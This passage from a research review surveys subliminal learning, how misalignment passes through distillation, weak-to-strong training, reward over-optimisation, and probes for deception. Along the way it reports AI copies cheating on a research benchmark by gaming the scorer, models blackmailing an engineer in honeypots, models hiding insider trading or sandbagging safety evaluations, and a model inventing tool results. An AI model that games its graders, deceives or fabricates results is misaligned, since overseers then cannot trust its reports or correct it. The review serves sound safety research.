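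The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire anything from the teacher. If the student had trained on the inputs 1 and 0, its output would already have matched the teacher's and nothing would have passed. Even a student that moves towards the teacher overall may not acquire all of its traits. If the teacher had raised w₁ by 0.3 and lowered w₂ by 0.1, training on the inputs 1 and 1 would raise both of the student's weights by 0.02. The student would be closer to the teacher on w₁ but further from it on w₂.

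The theorem also covers only one small training step from a shared starting point, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher on extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit. Throughout training, its steps tended weakly but consistently towards the teacher's trait, and this tendency helped cause the transfer.

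Hidden transfer doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small language models that differ in known ways, such as their initial random weights or the order of their training data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students trained on the teacher's numbers had a stronger preference for its animal than any of the control students. Among those students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and data order, only 19 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That is still far more students than expected by chance, and one of them gained 61 points. Using a teacher from a different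 model family therefore probably reduces hidden transfer a great deal, but can't be relied on to prevent it.

Tang and colleagues also found that the measured strength of a teacher's preference doesn't fully determine how much of it students acquire. They gave some teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents about how popular bears are. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers' preference about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it. Two teachers with the same score on a test of values could therefore affect their students differently.

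Hidden transfer between unrelated models can be stronger when a teacher chooses the training data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a method other researchers had developed for this. They started with 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. They calculated how much an instruction to be evil increased the teacher's preference for that answer, and kept the 25,000 pairs with the largest increases. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but every student trained on them became more misaligned, including four that weren't related to the teacher. The method also worked for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

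This experiment is particularly relevant to Clancy's proposal because his teacher would mostly judge answers. It is also one of the few here with students larger than their teacher. The teacher had about one billion weights, and several of the students had seven or eight billion. However, the researchers chose the pairs to produce this effect. A flawed teacher that marked every pair it received would probably leave a weaker signal.

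### Passing on misalignment through three kinds of training

Tests with favourite animals provide little evidence about how a serious fault would spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The researchers made their teachers misbehave through emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known example, researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it went on to endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny.

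Askin and colleagues tested how far misalignment spreads beyond the subject and task a model was trained on. They paired each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), which gave 12 combinations. For each combination, they trained a separate model on bad answers and then tested it on all 12. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

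Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. For instance, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was likely to be a bad sports tutor too, but it usually summarised better than it tutored. This suggests that when testing a teacher, varying the tasks matters more than varying the subjects. A teacher that behaves well when it gives advice might still behave badly when it marks other models' work.

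The misaligned models then became teachers. Each student started as the well-behaved model its teacher had come from, and learned from ordinary requests on a wide range of topics. Some students imitated the teacher's text, some matched its full token probabilities, and some learned from the teacher's scores on text the students wrote themselves (on-policy distillation). Before training a student on any text the teacher wrote, the researchers used a separate model to filter out bad answers, applying stricter standards than they used in the tests.

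The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model.

| How the student learned | Misaligned answers after training on varied requests | Misaligned answers after training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
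| Matching the teacher's full token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The on-policy result is the most surprising, since these students never saw any text written by the teacher. They might have become misaligned because they wrote a few bad answers by chance and the teacher reinforced them. To test this, Askin and colleagues removed the students' misaligned answers before training on the rest. The filter took out 15 to 20 per cent of the text, but after three rounds of training the students were as misaligned as without it, so the teacher's scores on acceptable answers were enough to pass on the misalignment.

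Tang and colleagues' work with teachers that preferred bears suggests how this can happen. They screened the training text for references to bears, but bear-related words still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. The student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. When the researchers left 43 animal names out of the calculation, the student picked up much less of the preference, but still some. Part of the signal was therefore visible in the teacher's probabilities but not in the text.

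Askin and colleagues also separated the influence of the teacher from that of the data. With one Qwen model, they trained two teachers, one to be a bad medical tutor and one to summarise sports badly, and paired each with its own answers and with the other's. Students of the tutor misbehaved in 52.8 per cent of tests when trained on the tutor's answers and 51.7 per cent when trained on the summariser's. Students of the summariser misbehaved in 16.4 per cent of tests when trained on the summariser's answers and 12.8 per cent when trained on the tutor's. The students also misbehaved in the same places as their teacher, whichever model had written the answers.

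The choice of training data mostly affected how much misalignment passed to the students. Maths problems transmitted far less than varied requests, even though there were over six times as many of them, but they still transmitted some. In another test, the students learned to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities on the correct worked solutions that came with the problems. They still gave misaligned answers 21.8 per cent of the time, although someone inspecting that data would have found only correct mathematics.

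The teachers in these experiments were so badly misaligned that a few questions would have exposed them, and it isn't clear that a subtle fault would pass to a student as readily. The filter was itself a language model and may have missed some poor advice. If so, the transfer from varied requests is less mysterious than it looks. Neither caveat explains the transfer from correct maths solutions.

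Teachers pass on ordinary mistakes as well as misalignment. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sounds and text, and compared students with networks trained without the teacher. The students often weren't much more like the teacher than the other networks were. Where they were, their agreement with the teacher had increased more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. This is partly because networks trained without the teacher already agree with most of its right answers, which leaves less room for agreement to increase. But it means that a student may learn proportionally more of a teacher's mistakes than of its correct answers.

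### A good teacher can undo the damage

Askin and colleagues also trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher. All three kinds of training brought the students back close to the original model's level of good behaviour, which is the most encouraging result for Clancy's proposal. The training worked even when the text consisted of the same sort of bad answers that had made the students misaligned, as long as the well-behaved teacher supplied the probabilities.

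Good behaviour also passed more completely than bad. A misaligned teacher left its students less misaligned than itself, while a well-behaved teacher restored its students' good behaviour almost fully. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already had extensive safety training, and the bad behaviour was a narrow, recent addition. If so, the well-behaved teacher was mostly helping its students return to an earlier state. Clancy's teacher would have the harder task of giving good values to a student that never had them.

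### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a shortcut for training large models. Researchers usually freeze a large model's weights and train a small correction to them, rather than retrain all the weights. If W₀ is a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the corrected table is W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B has 4,000 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,000 columns, and α controls the size of the correction. When the rank, r, is 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

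Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the rank of the correction. One student model named the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so 20.8 per cent of the time at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When they retrained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Their explanation is that, when the correction is the right size, the easiest way to reproduce the teacher's habits with numbers is to reproduce the preference behind them.

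Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found much the same in three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. None acquired a preference when they retrained all its weights. Low-rank training did pass on a preference, but only with an adaptive optimiser, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On their account, the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its activations, and the numbers push the student's activations slightly in that direction.

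Two later results conflict with the claim that the effect depends on low-rank training. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a model of 160 million weights when they retrained all of them with plain gradient descent, although this needed much larger steps than adaptive gradient descent. Hu and colleagues used no low-rank correction and trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into numbers at the start of the calculation. The effect grew stronger, and it even appeared in two Llama models that had shown almost none of it with the usual method.

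Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require low-rank training, and the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong. But Tang and colleagues' model is tiny by current standards, and Hu and colleagues left most of the weights frozen, so neither result shows a preference passing through numbers when researchers retrain all the weights of a model of ordinary size. Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training, so their findings about misalignment can't settle the question. The original experiments with GPT-4.1 can't either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

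Nief and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that the effect is fragile. It depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They trained one student to love wolves under a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead used the model's real name, Qwen, it mentioned them 0.9 per cent of the time, less than before training.

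They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. That should reassure developers who worry about faults spreading widely by accident, but it also makes the student harder to test. A tester who used the Qwen prompt would have found no sign of a preference that appeared nearly every time under another prompt.

### Looking for the signal in the data

People can't find these traits by reading the numbers, and Cloud and colleagues found that language models can't either. Hu and colleagues had more success by searching for the instruction that best predicts the data. Suppose a teacher wrote its answers under the instruction s\*. For any instruction s, we can measure how badly the same model, given s, predicts those answers. The average error is a fixed amount plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions under s\* and under s. The divergence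 is zero when s is s\*, so in theory the instruction that predicts the data best is the teacher's.

Trying every possible instruction is impractical, so Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first finds a string of numbers that works as well as possible in place of an instruction, even if the numbers don't correspond to any words. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In tests with four animals, 18 of the 20 instructions it produced named the right animal. It often succeeded even when a student trained on the same data hadn't acquired the preference, which means the data contained a signal that the student's training had failed to pick up.

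SALVE may work less well on a real teacher, whose values would come from training rather than an instruction. It was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by altering its activations. In about a third of those runs, the candidate instructions included one that named the animal, but SALVE selected another. Hu and colleagues suspect that a short text often can't capture everything that a change inside a network does.

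Other methods examine the student after training. Egan and colleagues have one teacher write several different sets of data, such as numbers, code and summaries, and train a copy of the same model on each. Each task changes the weights differently, but the teacher's trait should change them similarly in every copy. Their method, STIFLE, averages the changes, giving less importance to directions in which the copies differ. The result is a direction in weight space that they can exaggerate until the trait shows or remove to suppress it. Exaggerating it made a model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing it eliminated the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

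STIFLE is useful because nobody has to know the trait in advance. But it returns a direction even when the teacher has no fault, and Egan and colleagues recommend treating the result as a lead to investigate. They also assume that the tasks don't require the trait, which is true of a love of owls but may not be true of a fault in how the teacher judges answers. What all of a teacher's data have in common could also include its good values as well as its bad ones. So far, Egan and colleagues have tested the method only on animal preferences in one model.

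In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) use a "weight lens" that requires only a single student. It identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights, including some traits that hadn't shown up in the images used as a test.

Developers could also try to destroy the signal without identifying it, but the results are mixed. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrased data often still passed on the trait. Liminal training, an altered training procedure, worked better. It reduced the transfer while keeping much of what the student was supposed to learn. Kitkana and Arora found that the same procedure did not stop the transfer in their digit-reading network.

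Filtering training data can itself give a model a preference, even when the remaining data look clean. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers that no teacher had written, and changed the models' favourite animals by leaving certain numbers out. They had to calculate which numbers to leave out, so an ordinary filter probably wouldn't do this by accident, and they describe the work as preliminary.

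### What a developer would still need to know

Inspecting the training data is worthwhile because it can remove obvious faults and newer methods can find some hidden ones, but it can't replace knowing the teacher's values. Whether the same correct maths solutions are harmful depends on the teacher that wrote them, and in on-policy distillation the teacher doesn't write any text to inspect. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. The detection methods don't remove that dependence, because they have mostly succeeded with a single, easily named planted preference, and a teacher's values are unlikely to be so simple.

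Almost all the students in these experiments started out as the teacher's equals, usually as copies of the same model. Clancy's teacher would have to train students that were stronger than itself and less like it with each generation. The theorem wouldn't apply to them, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hidden transfer would usually be weaker. This would give the students some protection from the teacher's undetected faults. But it would also weaken the hidden transfer of good values, which would have to reach the students mainly through what the teacher openly wrote, chose and scored.

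## Experiments with students stronger than their teacher

Even if developers found a teacher with good values, they would still need its signal to work on a student that knows more than the teacher does. The student could copy the teacher's mistakes, wasting much of its own knowledge, or learn to exploit them. Researchers have studied copying by having small models label data for large ones, and exploitation by training models to get high scores from imperfect judges.

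### Learning from a weaker teacher

Most work on copying follows an experiment that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran at OpenAI and reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Because no such systems were available to test, they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system.

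They first trained the small model on a task with known answers. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the large model on the correct answers, which showed how well it could do with a perfect teacher. This was the ceiling. They then calculated what fraction of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed:

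performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of test questions right, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student gets 80 per cent, the PGR is 20/30, or about 0.67. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 sets of language questions (including some about ethics), on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred. The students nearly always beat their teachers. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much weaker model. On the preference task, students usually closed only about a tenth of it. The preference result is discouraging for Clancy's proposal because choosing the better of two replies is the task most like his teacher's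 job.

The students could beat their teachers because they had already learned a great deal from their original training text. On this account, the teacher's labels mostly determine which of its abilities the student uses. An essay with the same title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader knows the language well enough not to learn the typos as rules, so they learn roughly what a corrected textbook would have taught.

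This protection is only partial. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to learn the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With their weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

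The essay argues that a strong enough student, given enough labels, should learn to imitate its teacher, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend over the range they tested, with larger students copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But they warn that their students' training had not required them to learn much about how small models behave, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people say. The essay makes a related point about students that have already seen a lot of the teacher's writing. This could be a particular problem for Clancy's plan, because if one model taught every generation, its writing would probably end up in a lot of later training data, and its students would be good at predicting its mistakes.

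### Claude's attempts to improve the student

Results on the preference task have since improved, at least for small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student had 4 billion and had received no chat training. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

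One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then uses that estimate to combine the teacher's label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being better than reply B. The teacher chooses B, but is right only 60 per cent of the time on such pairs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A being better are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.32 to 0.12, which is a 73 per cent chance. The student therefore trains on a label that favours A.

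This is sensible when the student knows better, but worrying in a plan that relies on the teacher's values. A student with worse values than its teacher might also disagree confidently, and the method would treat the disagreement as the teacher's mistake. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) go further in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They found that some of a weak teacher's labels harm the student, so they trained a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and used the student's own answers for those. As such methods get better at overruling the teacher, the result depends more on what the student was like beforehand.

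Not all of Claude's methods worked elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the best one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, not the one that had scored 0.97. They suspect they measured Sonnet 4's own opinions too crudely, by asking it for a single letter, A or B.

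The copies of Claude also cheated. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, one ran the code to check whether it worked. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries. But the copies could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so the 0.97 may partly reflect a good fit to that test. The results on maths and code are probably a better guide to how the methods would do on a new problem.

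### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers could also try to remove the teacher's mistakes before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was correct from the teacher's activations as it finished writing the answer. They trained this network on questions with known answers, then used it to rate the teacher's answers to new questions. They trained the student only on the answers rated most trustworthy.

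The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. For general knowledge and chess, the teacher has 0.6 billion weights and the student has 14 billion. For maths, the teacher has 1.7 billion and the student has 8 billion.

| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Student trained on unfiltered labels | Student trained on trusted labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
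| General knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Training on trusted labels worked about as well as training on correct ones, and better in chess. The advantage in chess came mainly from which puzzles the filter chose. The student still solved 43.6 per cent when the researchers replaced the teacher's moves on those puzzles with the ones in the answer key. The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the result for a student of this size, which solved only 35.9 per cent after training on unfiltered labels for equally easy puzzles. The method did much worse with another family of models, in which a student with 13 billion weights solved 41.5 per cent of the chess puzzles after training on trusted labels and 54.5 per cent after training on correct ones.

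The general knowledge results also illustrate why a PGR close to 1 doesn't show that a student learned much from its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured improvement from the student's score before training, but Burns and colleagues' formula starts from the teacher's score. Under that formula, the student would have a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or about 0.78, before the teacher trained it.

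Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested a chain in which each student became the next teacher. A chess student with 14 billion weights solved 48.2 per cent of the puzzles at the end of the chain, compared with 44.1 per cent when it learned directly from the smallest model. Errors didn't accumulate along the chain, which is encouraging for the version of Clancy's plan in which each generation teaches the next. But the researchers had plenty of puzzles with known answers to train the filters used along the chain.

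Developers would need similar help to filter a teacher's moral judgements. A filter trained on cases that people can check could fail like the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by learning to recognise what merely looks right to people. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filters worked on new questions in a familiar format, but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Strict filtering also leaves the student less to learn from. In one test, keeping the share of wrong labels below 10 per cent meant discarding about 84 per cent of the labels. A teacher could give only the answers it was sure about, but the student would get no guidance on the other questions.

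### Unfamiliar data and other good properties

A teacher of future models would have to judge work unlike anything in its own training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training fails when the data change in this way, and that the student often ends up worse than its teachers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student that scores 55 per cent has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about −0.17.

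Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It did over 30 per cent better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. These results are a reason to prefer several teachers to one, although developers would then have to verify more than one network.

A developer would want to pass on more than accuracy. In *Generalizing Trust*, Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could become fairer than its teacher, more reliable on unfamiliar data, harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, and less likely to leak private data. When they added a term encouraging these properties to the training of both models, the student surpassed the teacher on all of them except privacy.

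In an earlier version of the paper, *Generalizing Trust* (2025), giving only the teacher the special training raised its resistance to altered inputs from 71 to 78 per cent. Its students became more resistant too, but no longer surpassed it. They still did better than the improved teacher on only one property, reliability on unfamiliar data. For most of these properties, then, improving the teacher was not enough, and the developers had to train the student for the property directly, which required a way to measure it. They have no comparable measure for good values in general.

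### Training against a teacher's scores

In the experiments so far, the student learned from labels already collected. If the teacher instead scores whatever the student writes, training will push the student towards answers that the teacher overrates, a problem called over-optimisation. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their students predicted people's preferences, but left open whether those predictions would stay accurate if another model were trained to score well on them.

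Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured over-optimisation in an artificial setting. They treated the score from one large "gold" model as the true quality of an answer. Smaller "proxy" models learned to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then either had another model write many answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, or trained that model by reinforcement learning to raise the proxy's score.

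The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score continued to rise. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's behaviour before and after the selection. The values of α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. It is down to 0.8 when d is 4, and all of it is gone when d is 5.

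Random errors in the proxy's scores would not alone explain this. If each score is the answer's true quality plus noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, then an answer that scores one point higher is better by half a point on average. Selecting for higher scores would be inefficient, but it would still raise true quality on average. Since true quality fell, the proxy must have made some other kind of error, such as errors that are worst on the unusual answers that heavy selection finds.

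Gao and colleagues also compared students with 1.2 and 6 billion weights. Surprisingly, the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about as large. This is mildly reassuring about stronger students, but both models are small and old by current standards, and a modern model may be able to infer what its judge tends to miss.

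More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The greatest true gain they could get was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence they allowed between the trained model and the original. Beyond the point where K equals log M, further training brings no more true gain and risks making the answers worse. To double the gain, a developer has to make log M four times as large. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

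A teacher model can produce comparisons far more cheaply than people can, so Clancy's plan would help here. But Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so their results concern how well a proxy can learn those preferences from limited data. If Clancy's teacher replaced the gold model, more comparisons would teach the proxy the teacher's preferences more exactly, including any mistaken ones.

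Teachers sometimes misjudge a student's work when they score it token by token. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation on maths problems. They averaged the teacher's scores over each solution and compared the result with whether the final answer was correct. A substantial fraction of these averages favoured wrong solutions or counted against correct ones. This could happen when a wrong solution was made of familiar-looking steps, or when a correct one was unlike the teacher's own.

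When the researchers discarded the solutions with misleading scores, a student with 4 billion weights averaged 45.9 per cent on seven maths tests, compared with 40.7 per cent after ordinary on-policy distillation. The teacher was larger than the student and had extra training in maths. A teacher weaker than its student would probably give misleading scores more often, since it would assign low probability to more of the student's correct solutions. Filtering also requires knowing which final answers are correct.

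### How a well-meaning teacher can reward a bad answer

Suppose a hospital asks the student for a program that calculates doses of a drug. The student could write a program that works for most patients but gives no dose for people with kidney disease, because the student couldn't solve that case. Or it could write one that gives a dose for everyone, but too high a dose for people with kidney disease.

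The teacher cares about patients and would give the second program 0 out of 10 if it noticed the overdose, but the error is deep in a calculation that the teacher can't follow. It gives the first program 7 because it is honest but incomplete, and the second 9 because it seems to do everything the hospital asked. If the teacher catches such errors with probability c, the second program scores 9(1 − c) on average, which is more than 7 when c is less than 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Below that point, training pushes the student towards dangerous programs that look complete, even though the teacher has good values and marks honestly. As the student gets better at writing programs that the teacher can't follow, c will tend to fall.

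The teacher could protect patients by giving low marks to anything it can't check. But it would also give low marks to correct programs that are too advanced for it, and the student would learn not to write them. This would limit its students to roughly what it could check, which defeats much of the purpose of training stronger ones.

The teacher might do better as a critic. It may not be able to calculate the right dose for someone with kidney disease, but it could still flag that case for the student to check. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticised a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model then revised them. A critic with 3.8 billion weights raised the score of a model with 14 billion weights from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on a test of following instructions.

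Some of that gain probably came from having a second try, because the score still rose to 68.3 per cent when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones. On a set of hard science questions, where the model had 16 attempts at each, it did slightly worse with similarly bad critiques than with none. When Jin and colleagues later trained the stronger model with this method, they kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so they again needed to know the correct answers. The method also depends on the student acting on the critic's advice in good faith.

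### Right answers and good values

Nearly all these experiments depend on known answers. Researchers need a ceiling to calculate a PGR, and they find it by training the student on correct labels. Nobody has a set of correct labels for how a model should behave in situations that people can't judge. In an August 2026 post on automated alignment research, Anthropic similarly distinguishes problems that an objective benchmark can grade from problems where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed.

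The tasks here that come closest to testing values are the questions about ethics and the choices between chatbot replies. A student that does well on these can recognise what people consider right or helpful, but it may not act on it. The models that blackmailed an engineer in Anthropic's honeypots could almost certainly have said that blackmail was wrong.

A high average can also hide a serious fault. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, a student with a PGR of 0.97 scores 89.1 per cent. The missing 0.9 percentage points could come from scattered mistakes, or entirely from cases in which the student would gain by deceiving someone.

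There is still a reasonable argument for optimism about values. The essay on weak-to-strong generalisation suggests that the method can bring out roughly the best of what is in the student's original training text, but may not get beyond it. That is a serious limit for a student meant to make superhuman discoveries. It matters less for values, because developers want the student to have good human values, and people have written so much about those that a weak teacher might only have to point to them. The student would still have to apply them in situations that nobody has written about, and the evidence from Jeon and colleagues on this is discouraging.

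Researchers could test this more directly by giving a strong student a known bad trait and checking whether a weaker, well-behaved teacher can remove it. Askin and colleagues repaired misaligned students this way, but with teachers as capable as the students. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the students lacked an ability or hadn't yet learned to apply it, and the researchers had not given them any goal that conflicted with what the teacher was teaching.

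## Attempts to read values from a model's activations

White-box methods, which inspect a model's weights or activations, might help researchers predict how a teacher would mark answers unlike any in its tests.

A representation of honesty could be active in a teacher model for several reasons. A model needs some representation of honesty to explain the word or to write a novel about a con man, whether or not it tends to tell the truth. A model that tells the truth only because it predicts that someone will check has one too. If a developer finds the representation active while a teacher marks an essay, the teacher may be about to mark honestly, or the activity may only reflect the examiner's preference for honesty. To distinguish these cases, the developer has to know how the representation affects the marks and whether that effect would persist if nobody were checking.

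### Probes and the trouble with staged lies

The simplest readout is a linear probe. The network's activations at a chosen layer and token form a list of numbers, h. The probe has its own list of weights, w, and one more number, b, and its output is

score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers record the activations for many honest and dishonest statements, then adjust w and b until the dishonest ones score above zero and the honest ones below. The network itself doesn't change. Probes are cheap, but Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, warns that even a very accurate one may pick up information that the network never uses.

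A probe can also be perfectly accurate in the laboratory and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose researchers have a model answer 1,000 questions truthfully, then answer the same questions as a con man would. For simplicity, assume its activations contain only two numbers. The first measures how far the model is playing a role, and the second measures how far its statement departs from what it represents as true. The truthful answers give (0, 0), and the con man's answers give (2, 1) because the role leaves a stronger trace than the falsehood.

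A common way to choose the weights is to subtract the average truthful activation from the average dishonest one, which gives w = (2, 1). Setting b to −2.5 puts the dividing line halfway between the two groups. Every lie then scores 2×2 + 1×1 − 2.5 = 2.5 and every truthful answer scores −2.5, so the probe classifies them all correctly.

If a teacher gives a dishonest mark without playing a character, its activations are (0, 1), which score −1.5, so the probe counts the mark as honest. If a model plays a character who tells the truth, its activations are (2, 0), which score 1.5, so the probe counts the statement as a lie. Using the same questions for both groups did at least prevent the probe from relying on topic. If the lies had all been about money and the truths about geography, the probe could have learned to detect money.

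Researchers could improve this probe by adding truthful role-play and ordinary lies to its training data. Truthful role-play is easy to produce, but ordinary lies aren't, because a model that lies when told to is still following an instruction.

Probes trained on staged lies have nevertheless done well on more realistic ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used simple role-play and instructions to be honest or deceptive to train probes on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They then tested the probes in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies in these scenarios. This suggests that it had learned more than the roles in its training data.

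The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. Suppose a teacher writes 10 million training labels, 1,000 of them dishonest. If the same rates applied, the probe would catch at least 950 of the dishonest labels but also flag about 100,000 honest ones.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether such figures would hold for a model that deceived people for its own reasons. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that they lack the examples they need to find out. Calling a statement deceptive means claiming that the model represented something else as true and was trying to mislead, and these are the internal facts that the detector is supposed to reveal.

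In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without saying so. These examples are less artificial because nobody had told the model to lie, and the invented results were certainly false. But researchers still have to infer whether the model represented a result as false or produced it in the same way as any other plausible text.

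### Preferences and traits

Honesty is only one of the values a teacher needs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a model's preferences as a whole in *Utility Engineering*. They described two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500, and asked models which they preferred. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, chosen so that the utilities predicted the model's choices:

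P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

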